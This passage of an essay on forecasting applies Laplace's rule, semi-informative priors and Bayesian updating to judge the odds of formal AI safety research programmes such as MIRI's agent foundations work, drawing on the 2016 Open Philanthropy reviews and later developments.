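Some people argue that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of about a hundred. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times more tractable would be solved by the next doubling, and few such easy problems are still open. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, roughly a thousand times the resources so far, to reach even a 10% chance. Most problems that people can solve in principle look easier than that. If this is right, a donor can't misjudge a formal approach's tractability by much, and should think harder about how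 much is at stake and how many people are already working on it.

But the argument assumes that the box model fits. Its supporters exclude problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Dickson would put a mathematical model of the human body in the second group. A school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem and tried every method she knows may have far less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, unless she can learn new methods. Formal researchers are better off than the student because they can invent new methods, but the hundredfold limit cannot be used to answer a critic who thinks they have no workable method yet.

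### Laplace's rule

Another way to turn ignorance into a number is to count failed attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a trial that people repeat many times with the same unknown chance q of success. Someone who knows nothing about q treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures in a row, this person weights each value by (1 − q)^n, the probability that a trial with that chance would fail n times. The average of q under these weights is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

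∫ q(1 − q)^n dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

The chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/2 before any trials and 1/12 after ten failures. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). This is one minus the product of the chances of failing each of those trials, and most of the terms in the product cancel.

MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013. If each of the 13 years since then counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 42% chance (10/24) of success in the next ten years. If the count starts with the organisation's founding in 2000, the chance is 27% (10/37). Both figures look far too high, because the rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year counted.

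The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. If a trial is a year, the rule implies that researchers had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years of starting. The chance is 83% if a trial is two years and 99% if it is a month.

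Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show the same fault with two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. The other treats it as ten trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's repair amounts to cutting time into ever smaller pieces. After a period T without success, the chance of no success in a further period t is then

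1 / (1 + t/T)

The choice of time unit hardly matters when the record is long. In a discussion of *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, Nuño Sempere calculates that a conjecture open for 20 years has a 4.5% chance of being solved next year if each trial is a year, and 4.8% if each is a month. His experiment applies Laplace's rule to 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022. It predicts with 90% confidence that mathematicians will settle between 23 and 40 of them in ten years, or 11% to 19% of the list. Earlier fits to conjectures would suggest 6% to 10%. The results will show which forecast is closer, but one reader pointed out that the fates of conjectures are probably correlated, so the list may provide much less evidence than 206 independent tests would.

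The repaired rule is consistent but just as optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, which describes formal AI safety well. If the invented programme's donor measured effort in money instead of years, t would be $100 million and T $33 million, and the chance of success would be 1 − 1/4, or 75%, compared with 10% in the box. The results differ because the repaired rule gives a 50% chance of success each time total effort doubles, while the donor's inputs to the box give 5%, and ignorance of the difficulty is not enough to justify either figure.

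### Starting lower than a half

Davidson's remedy, in his report for Open Philanthropy, was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule behaves as if people had seen two imaginary trials before they started, one success and one failure. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures. If the total number of imaginary trials is 1/f, one of which succeeded, the first real trial has a chance of f. After n real failures there have been 1/f + n trials in all, still with one success, so the next trial succeeds with probability

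1 / (1/f + n)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). Davidson calls this a semi-informative prior because the forecaster picks f using some knowledge of how long ambitious projects take, but ignores evidence about how close this project is to success.

Davidson favoured values of f between 1/1,000 and 1/100 for AGI, with a year as the trial, based on several reference classes that he considered weak. One was a set of 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals, which had taken a median of 75 years. The forecaster can also derive f from a success rate. If 10% of famous conjectures are solved within ten years, then 10/(1/f + 9) = 0.10, and f is 1/91. If 6% are, f is about 1/158. After 13 years without success since 2013, a formal approach's chance of solving its problems in the next ten years is as follows.

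| First-trial probability f | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 42% |
| 1/91 (conjectures, higher rate) | 9% |
| 1/158 (conjectures, lower rate) | 6% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value for AGI) | 3% |
| 1/1,000 (his low value for AGI) | 1% |

Past failures barely lower the estimate here. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, then 13 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/313. A forecaster who ends with a very low probability must therefore have started with a very low one.

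If the forecaster chooses f so that the chance over the first ten years stays the same, switching from years to months no longer changes the estimate, but switching from years to effort still does. The earlier work used $33 million over 13 years. If one trial is an average year of that spending, the programme's $100 million would fund 39 trials. With f at 1/100, the chance of success is 39/151, or 26%, compared with 8% for ten ordinary years. Davidson found a similar effect for AGI, where counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years multiplied his estimates by two to four. A donor who believes that money speeds up mathematics should count effort. If the work mostly has to wait for somebody to have the right idea, calendar years may be the better unit.

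A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that repeated attempts at one goal are not independent trials. If a proof fails this year because a crucial idea is missing, the idea will probably be missing next year too. Davidson agreed that assuming independence is unrealistic, but argued that one can treat his formula as a probability distribution over the total effort required. He compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. That model gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two estimates were within a factor of two of each other. This later closeness is less reassuring for formal AI safety, which is still in the early years, when the estimates are far apart.

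Impossible problems need separate treatment in this method as well. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of eventually succeeding approaches 1 as the number of future trials grows, even if the problem is impossible. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* criticises the rule for giving no special weight to "always" and "never", and *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* points out that the rule makes a chance below 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Davidson reserved 10% of his initial belief for the possibility that AGI is impossible. A donor might reserve more for the possibility that nobody can prove a guarantee about a machine smarter than its makers.

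### Eighteen per cent or one in a million

In 2017 the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group deciding where to give £10,000, modelled a donation to MIRI. It represented the chance that MIRI would solve its research agenda with a Beta(10, 45) distribution, which has a mean of 18%.

A Beta distribution with parameters a and b spreads belief over the possible values of a probability. Its mean is a/(a + b), which is 10/55 for the Beta(10, 45) used here. Laplace's starting point, with every value equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). Each observed success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Someone who started from Beta(1, 1) would therefore reach Beta(10, 45) after observing 9 successes and 44 failures among comparable research programmes, but nobody had 53 such programmes to observe.

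The Beta(10, 45) distribution is also very narrow, with 90% of its weight between about 10% and 27% and less than a billionth below 1%. For a decision made once, on today's information, only the mean matters, and a much vaguer distribution such as Beta(0.2, 0.9) has the same mean. But if one comparable programme failed, the vague distribution's mean would fall from 18% to under 10%, while the mean of Beta(10, 45) would barely move. Halving that mean would take 55 failures in a row.

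A commenter on the project's work objected that one in a million was at least as defensible as 18%. The commenter argued that the Poincaré conjecture had taken academic mathematicians about a century of intense work, and that MIRI's problems were probably harder than almost any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. MIRI was also a small team working largely outside academia. The commenter compared its task to settling P versus NP before anyone else did.

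Another commenter thought 18% was reasonable but one in a million was very wrong, even as a chance per year, because one in a million is many orders of magnitude below the rate at which researchers solve the questions they set themselves. That rate is a poor guide too, since most researchers choose questions they expect to be able to answer. Famous conjectures are less subject to this bias, and researchers resolve about 1% of them a year. For the chance of success over ten years to be as low as one in a million, the approach would have to require five or six independent results, each as hard as a famous conjecture. Being first to solve a problem is also harder than solving it, but a donor who wants safe AI has no reason to care whether MIRI or somebody else solves it.

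In the box model, suppose MIRI could quadruple the total effort on its agenda, and let y again be a thousand times the effort so far. A chance of 18% then requires p to be about 0.9, which means being 90% sure that a thousandfold effort would solve the agenda. A chance of one in a million requires p to be about 0.000005, which means being 99.9995% sure that a thousandfold effort would fail. The commenter who proposed one in a million was trying to show how little anybody knew about MIRI's chances, but in this model one would need to know far more to justify that estimate than to justify 18%.

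## Revising the estimate as results come in

A donor can revise the starting probability as results arrive from each step of the invented programme, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio as Ana did.

Suppose that after a year the programme's mathematicians prove a hard lemma. The donor judges this twice as likely if they will go on to solve their technical problems in time as if they won't. The chance of solving the problems stood at 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 0.18. In the same year, AI developers commit themselves further to a kind of system that the guarantee describes badly, and the donor judges this twice as likely if the guarantee won't fit as if it will. The chance of fitting stood at 0.25, or 1 to 3. A likelihood ratio of 1/2 makes the odds 1 to 6 and the probability 1/7, or 0.14. The chances of use and of averting a catastrophe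 haven't changed, so the whole programme now has a chance of

2/11 × 1/7 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0026

The donor's estimate has risen only from 0.25% to 0.26% in twelve months, even though a mathematician on the programme has had an excellent year.

The 0.25 was the chance that the guarantee fits *given* a solution. So to revise it, the donor has to assume there is a solution and compare how likely the developers' choice would be if the guarantee fits with how likely it would be if the guarantee doesn't fit.

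Ana got her ratio by counting old conjectures, but the donor has to rely on judgment, and it is easy to judge generously after the event. A lemma looks like just what a successful programme would produce, and a year without one looks like groundwork. The donor can guard against this by writing down beforehand which observations would matter and how likely each would be if the programme will succeed and if it won't. Say the donor gives the lemma a 60% chance of arriving within the year if the programme will succeed and a 30% chance if it won't. Its arrival would then raise the donor's estimate of success from 0.10 to 0.18, and its absence, with a ratio of 0.4/0.7, would lower the estimate to 0.06. The overall probability of the lemma arriving is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.33. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.33 × 0.18 + 0.67 × 0.06, which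 is 0.10 again. It is therefore inconsistent to plan to raise the estimate if the lemma arrives but leave it unchanged if it doesn't.

### The tests of 2013

Yudkowsky asked Shulman for a commitment of this kind in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Shulman's answer was two advances that researchers like Norvig judged to be as big as Pearl's causal networks. Yudkowsky replied that one should already count. For example, if MIRI had a 1% chance of making one such advance by Shulman's method and a 20% chance by Yudkowsky's (both figures are invented), making one would multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's method by 20.

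MIRI hasn't produced two such advances, and it probably hasn't produced one. Its best candidate is logical induction, which Timelines calls a major breakthrough. But AI researchers in general don't regard it nearly as highly as Pearl's networks, which helped earn him the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Yudkowsky said that a team with two breakthroughs that big probably shouldn't publish them, because much smaller results would be enough to attract funding, though it might show them to a trusted committee. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most new research private by default, so for a while an outsider who saw no breakthrough couldn't tell whether MIRI had none or was hiding one. MIRI's 2020 account of that research largely removed the doubt.

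Shulman also proposed that a jury of independent AI experts, blinded as far as possible, compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of people with similar or better credentials. If the jury found MIRI many times more productive, he would say that his model was badly wrong. He didn't think Yudkowsky would predict that MIRI would win, and Yudkowsky didn't. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything without overwhelming evidence and would have rejected molecular nanotechnology, for example. He did not expect MIRI to meet such a standard "before the end of the world". Shulman answered that a panel of America's National Academy of Sciences had found nanotechnology possible, and that its leading advocate, Eric Drexler, had never sought a more detailed expert review.

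There is no sign that anyone convened Shulman's jury. He also made an easier offer. If MIRI listed what it planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years, he would pick an item and make a prediction about it. A donor to any research programme could ask for a similar list.

### The nearest thing to a jury

Three years later, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a similar review. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all in HRAD, and sent the four written papers to four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, which was still confidential. There was no comparison group, and at least one reviewer knew the work was MIRI's from having looked at its other papers. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI's selection also favoured work by newer staff.

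Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that reason about their own proofs, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy thought the total output was similar to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Shulman's jury would have had to find MIRI many times more productive than its peers, and this evidence counts against that. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year.

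*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints the expectations MIRI wrote down before the reviews came in. For one paper on logical uncertainty, Soares gave outside reviewers a 20% chance of calling it good, 60% of being lukewarm and 20% of calling it bad. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good review, so he underestimated the one that did best. His other forecasts were about right, which is to his credit but doesn't settle how informative the reviews are. MIRI had also said that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to understand the problem.

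If MIRI was right about that, each lukewarm review is only weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed if the progress is real and a 95% chance if it isn't. One unimpressed reviewer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and one enthusiast has a ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4. It therefore takes about eight unimpressed reviewers to cancel one enthusiast, provided that they judge independently. A donor who accepts MIRI's account of reviewers should barely react to a lukewarm one, react strongly to an enthusiast, and keep count of how many people had the chance to be enthusiastic.

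The following year, a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and was generally regarded as outstanding in the field wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work, and the review was a main reason for its new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

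A donor following these events could easily count one result three times, once for the theorem, once for the review and once for the grant. If the donor gave each a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds of solving the problems would rise from 1:9 to 8:9, and the probability from 0.10 to 0.47. Counting the theorem alone gives 0.18. The review justifies some further adjustment because it added an able person's judgement of how good the theorem was. The grant gave outsiders almost no information that wasn't in the review.

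Yudkowsky's comments before the reviews make the evidence harder to use. He thought progress in the field mostly meant clarifying the problems. His example was a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, for an AI that doesn't mind whether people switch it off. Yudkowsky said the proposal failed completely but left people with a definite open problem. He expected the techniques that finally work to have simple cores that any reviewer would believe they could have thought of, and he took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". By this standard, a reviewer's admiration for hard mathematics doesn't count in a programme's favour. He may well be right about young sciences. But if neither impressive nor unimpressive results count against a programme, its supporters need to name something else that would.

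### Which step MIRI's results bear on

The tiling agents work was under way when Hurford asked his question. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wanted a design for an agent that can approve a successor of the same design, and so on indefinitely, as identical tiles cover a floor. An agent can get round the Löbian obstacle to this by giving each successor a slightly weaker logic than its own, since a stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound, but the logic can be weakened only a finite number of times. A reviewer in 2016 suggested accepting this limit and choosing a large enough number of generations. Soares replied that such fixes treat the symptom, which MIRI was using to find out what was wrong with existing models of reasoning.

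For the donor, this work is modest evidence that researchers can solve the problems. Yudkowsky said it had taken him years of persistence just to state the tiling problem, and a neglected field needs people who can find precise questions. But another reviewer doubted that the obstacle would affect a reasoner that uses probabilities and judges its own reliability the way people judge theirs. Soares agreed with most of this, remarking that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. Removing the obstacle for idealised agents is worth less if realistic agents don't face it.

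Logical induction is stronger evidence about the same step. MIRI had one method that respected logical relations between statements, so that two statements known to exclude each other never got probabilities adding to more than 1. It had another that learned from patterns such as the digits of π. The obvious ways of achieving each were incompatible, but logical induction achieved both. It is much weaker evidence about whether HRAD fits the AI that people build. A reviewer of an earlier paper complained that algorithms that work through all possible proofs take exponential time. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress because earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all.

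Partial results like these are common in programmes that fail. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is consistent and complete, which was the kind of result Hilbert had asked for. Two years later Gödel's theorems showed that it could not be extended to the whole of arithmetic. A donor to Hilbert's programme in 1930 would have done better to ask how often programmes that fail get that far than to count arithmetic as half done.

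A closer example comes from MIRI itself, which in 2017 began looking for practical foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Both reports may have been accurate, because steady progress can still be too slow. Soares wrote that they were stopping partly because the work was moving too slowly relative to the arrival of advanced AI.

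Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Poor execution at MIRI would be almost no evidence against the invented programme, which a different team would run. A flawed theory would matter only if the programme shared it. An unexpectedly hard subject would lower every team's chances. A donor who doesn't know which explanation is right should lower the estimate by less than MIRI's leaders lowered theirs. The research that failed was also not HRAD, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

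The donor could easily count this failure twice as well. The invented 0.10 already allows for $33 million of earlier work without a solution. If that sum included a project like MIRI's, the estimate already reflects its failure. The donor would have reason to change it further only if they learned something more than that the project spent the money without solving the problem.

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally said the work on agent foundations was a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee said a later, ambitious research push had been the right bet but had yielded essentially nothing. This is some evidence for the modest aim among the three Rice distinguished for HRAD, that researchers become less confused, but no evidence that anybody is close to a theory precise enough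 to build from.

### Running out of time

By January 2024 MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research, the wider effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would move fast enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. That December MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some technical work.

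Evidence about the pace of AI progress mainly affects the chance that the programme will succeed in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median researcher there expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. A closer deadline leaves the hypothetical programme less time to spend its money, which can halve its chance of solving its problems even if the mathematics is promising.

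MIRI changed its strategy partly because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected, which made policy work look better by comparison. The change therefore only partly reflects MIRI's confidence in research. A donor who has already lowered the estimate in response to GPT-4 shouldn't lower it again because MIRI did so for the same reason.

One commenter on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up too early, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried their own original line of attack, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The commenter also argued that most observers see little sign of a conceptual advance until it arrives, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dispensed with it. If programmes that will succeed and programmes that will fail look alike for most of their lives, slow visible progress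 has a likelihood ratio near 1. This argument has some merit, but it also implies that encouraging partial results are weak evidence, and Einstein is an example chosen with hindsight. Nor does the argument address whether the work can succeed before the deadline.

### The rise of large trained networks

The strongest evidence about whether formal work would apply to advanced AI came from outside the formal programmes. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Dewey's 25% estimate that HRAD would apply to advanced AI also depended heavily on the possibility that something else would replace machine learning. Since then, developers have made more and more progress with trained networks.

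Dewey didn't break down his 25%, but an invented breakdown shows how it could change. Suppose advanced AI had a 0.4 chance of departing from machine learning, and HRAD had a 0.55 chance of applying if it did and a 0.05 chance if it didn't. That gives 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the chance of a departure has since fallen to 0.2, the total is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15. The change is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about one half, as in the running example.

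Soares could reply that he never expected advanced AI to be built out of logic. He held that any general reasoner has to cope with questions it lacks the time to work out, including questions about itself, and that a system's rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate something unsound. On that view, the success of trained networks is only weak evidence against HRAD. But he also said in 2016 that, compared with Open Philanthropy's advisers, he thought it would be easier to use basic research to change which kind of transformative AI comes first. Ten years later, there is little sign that basic research on agents has changed the large developers' approach. That is a reason for caution about any formal programme that depends on developers adopting a different design.

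### Programmes that came after

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, starts from trained networks. Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate by treating events as independent until they find a reason not to. For example, they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two this way, though they can't prove that there are infinitely many. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed making this reasoning formal. ARC hopes to use it to estimate how often a network would do something terrible, even if nobody has ever seen the network do it.

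In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested a small version of the problem by comparing methods that search for inputs producing a rare output with methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activity. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching did better than extrapolating. The extrapolation methods are closer to what ARC wants, since a search may never find the input that sets off a catastrophe. So ARC's approach has a better chance of fitting than HRAD's, but this early result is only mildly encouraging evidence that it can be made to work.

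Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Her draft on approximating probabilities divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, and a revised version appeared in a logic journal in 2020. Her later work on infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose hypotheses may all be false. Each hypothesis leaves part of the world unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. MIRI's leaders named this work in 2020 as some of their most interesting public research. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on how far such an agent falls short of the best it could have done. These results are progress on the mathematical problems, but somebody would still have to connect them with the networks that developers train.

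ARIA's Safeguarded AI, the best-known public programme for guaranteed safe AI, has changed its target. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, from early 2024, was an attempt to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In late 2025 ARIA redirected effort from the programme's second technical area, machine learning, and widened the first, which builds mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now aims to build a broader mathematical toolkit and demonstrate its value in cybersecurity, and ARIA made the change because frontier AI was advancing rapidly. Dalrymple, who had launched the programme, became its technical adviser. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed the programme's funding as open.

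In January 2026, while he was still its director, Dalrymple said that governments couldn't assume advanced AI was reliable. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to ensure reliability was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He said the next best thing was to control and limit the harm. Dalrymple had every reason to hope the original aim would succeed, so his doubt is stronger evidence against its success than the same remark from a critic would be.

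A programme that narrows its aim can become more likely to solve its problems but less likely to succeed overall. Suppose the invented programme gave up its general guarantee for one about computer networks. Its chance of solving its problems might rise from 0.10 to 0.30, while its chance of averting a catastrophe fell from 0.2 to 0.05. The overall chance would drop from 0.25% to 0.19%, but a donor who updated only the first figure would report a great improvement. The narrower aim may still be the right choice if the chance of achieving the general guarantee has meanwhile fallen well below 0.10.

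### When proofs become cheap

Shulman suggested in 2013 that people could give modest AI systems small, checkable tasks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma. AI systems can now do this, and an OpenAI model has solved several of Erdős's open problems. But Wei Dai's objection to Shulman still stands. He replied that people would still be doing much of the work in such a scheme, perhaps most of it where the problem is philosophical.

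In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. Within hours it produced a proof that a computer could check. Mathematicians soon noticed that Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and that without the condition the statement followed from a known result. The proof was correct, but it proved a different statement from the one Erdős had intended. The omission was harmless here, but the condition missing from a safety specification could be a way of causing harm that nobody has listed.

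Theorems also become weaker evidence when AI makes proofs easier to produce. Ana's partial result had a likelihood ratio of 3, from shares of 60% and 20%. If AI raised these shares to 95% and 80%, the ratio would be about 1.2, and a partial result would raise a probability of 0.10 to only 0.12, instead of 0.25. A donor should then give less credit for another lemma and more for a specification that survives determined attempts to find a loophole in it.

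The box model gives a rough idea of how much the savings help. If AI cut the cost of proofs to a tenth and the invented programme's work were all proof, its $100 million would buy as much as $1 billion did before, and its chance of solving its problems would rise from 10% to 25%. But if half the original cost were for finding the right statement to prove, and that half stayed the same, the whole job would still cost 55% of what it did. The $100 million would then buy as much as $182 million did before, and the chance would rise only to 13%. Systems that can write proofs may also help developers build a dangerous AI sooner. If the programme could then spend only a third of its money before such an AI was built, its chance would be 7.5%, below the original 10%.

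## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

The donor's estimate for the invented programme is now 0.26%. Other people have thought about formal approaches for much longer, and some have published figures, from a little over 1% to more than 50%. Hardly any two of these figures are for the same event, so averaging them with the donor's own would not necessarily improve it.

### What the published figures are of

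The highest figure comes from John Wentworth, who is looking for a mathematical theory of agents and of abstraction, the way a mind sums up a complicated world in a few concepts. In 2021, *The Plan* gave his approach "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", though he expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 15 years. He planned to work out what agents are, then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. MIRI had made slow progress on similar theory, which he blamed on asking slightly the wrong questions. For example, MIRI had used proofs to study tiling, in which agents copy themselves. Wentworth would have treated tiling as a model of evolution, since organisms also copy themselves, and then checked the theory against biology.

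Wentworth still gave better than even odds in January 2023, according to The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023). But his target was changing. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hopes to search a trained AI's concepts for a good goal and point the AI at it, and he treats this as the middle of a range of possible routes. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports some mathematical progress on abstraction, calls the next step "wide open" and gives no odds. In 2021 he had expected the field to have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years, and that period is nearly over. A donor shouldn't assume that he would still say 50%.

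MIRI's own "medium" meant a lower probability than the word suggests. When the question came up again in a public session in 2016, Soares explained that the word came from old arguments about lottery-like odds, where 1% or 10% counts as medium. He was comfortable putting MIRI's chance above 1%. Shulman had called "medium" a big overestimate, but a figure of 5% would have satisfied them both.

| Who | Figure | Event |
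|---|---|---|
| Furcas, 2013 | Over 10%, "maybe 50%" | MIRI proves to have been valuable, given that the future goes well |
| Shulman, 2013 | Less than 10% | MIRI's existence averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened |
| Yosarian2, 2013 | Around 5% | MIRI directly has a big impact |
| Rain, 2013 | About 10% | Humanity is still around in a century or so |
| Soares, 2016 | Over 1% | MIRI ensures that the first general AI designs are easy to align |
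| Dewey, 2017 | About 10% | HRAD significantly helps developers, given that it matures |
| Oxford Prioritisation Project, 2017 | 18% | MIRI solves its research agenda |
| Wentworth, *The Plan* | Over 50% | His approach works before advanced AI arrives |

Rain offered the 10% as MIRI's chance, but another commenter in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* followed the link and found a prediction about human survival. Humanity could survive without MIRI's help, for instance if superhuman AI proves too hard to build. Furcas's 50% also shrinks when converted to the chance that the future goes well *and* MIRI proves valuable. He expected almost certain failure but named no figure. If he gave a good future a 5% chance, the converted figure is 2.5%.

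Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers about the odds of formal approaches. Two surveys from around 2021 asked about catastrophe, and their results depended heavily on who answered. A MIRI employee got replies from 44 people who worked on long-term AI problems. They gave a median chance of 30% that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. The median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among people who named another employer. The other survey had 75 respondents and a median of 10%, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. MIRI staff made up about a fifth of those who named an employer in the first survey, but only one in 43 in the second. The answer options may have mattered too, since the second survey offered fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%.

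### What the 2016 reviewers judged

Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI is still the most careful published attempt to get outside judgements of a formal programme. Open Philanthropy asked how much progress MIRI had made, and how much its research would reduce the risk from AI. The eight academics advised only on progress. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) considered the effect on risk, as did Dewey, who spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. These five then met the grant's decision-makers for a day to compare impressions.

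The advisers generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential compared with other work it might fund, and called this conclusion "particularly tentative". The professors' lukewarm reviews are almost no evidence of whether HRAD would fit advanced AI or avert a catastrophe, because nobody asked the professors about either question.

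We can't infer a probability from the $500,000 grant either. Open Philanthropy gave it partly because it doubted its own assessment, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years while few others did. It also credited MIRI with having described in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and hoped the money would bring more people into the field. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It could see a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

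Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. Alternatively, people who find such work promising may spend longer thinking about it.

### Who becomes an expert

A commenter in the 2013 thread asked whom a rich sponsor should hire to check MIRI's claims. Yudkowsky had no good answer. In his experience, people who spent years becoming experts on the subject tended to be sympathetic, and most others tended to "make up crap on the spot". Muehlhauser thought each judge would need hundreds of hours, and didn't know how to get 400 hours from someone like Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher.

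Suppose 100 capable people read an introduction to a formal approach. Ten find it promising enough to study for years, and eight of those end up in favour. A donor who polls those ten as the experts will find 80% support. If all 100 had studied it, support could have been anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on what the other 90 concluded. The poll can't narrow that range, but paying some of the 90 to study the approach properly might, and Open Philanthropy did roughly that.

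In 2013, Muehlhauser named two of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Christiano and Steinhardt, among the few people he would trust to pick a panel of judges, so they weren't hostile strangers. But the advisers shared assumptions. Open Philanthropy wrote that it and its advisers had an intuition that safety research works best when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning, which MIRI's research wasn't. If that intuition is wrong, their judgements are probably all wrong for the same reason.

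Shared errors greatly reduce what a panel is worth. Suppose that *n* judges are equally accurate on average and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates is only as informative as averaging those of 12/6.5, or fewer than two, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above two. So a donor learns more from one competent person with different training than from ten more professors in the same field.

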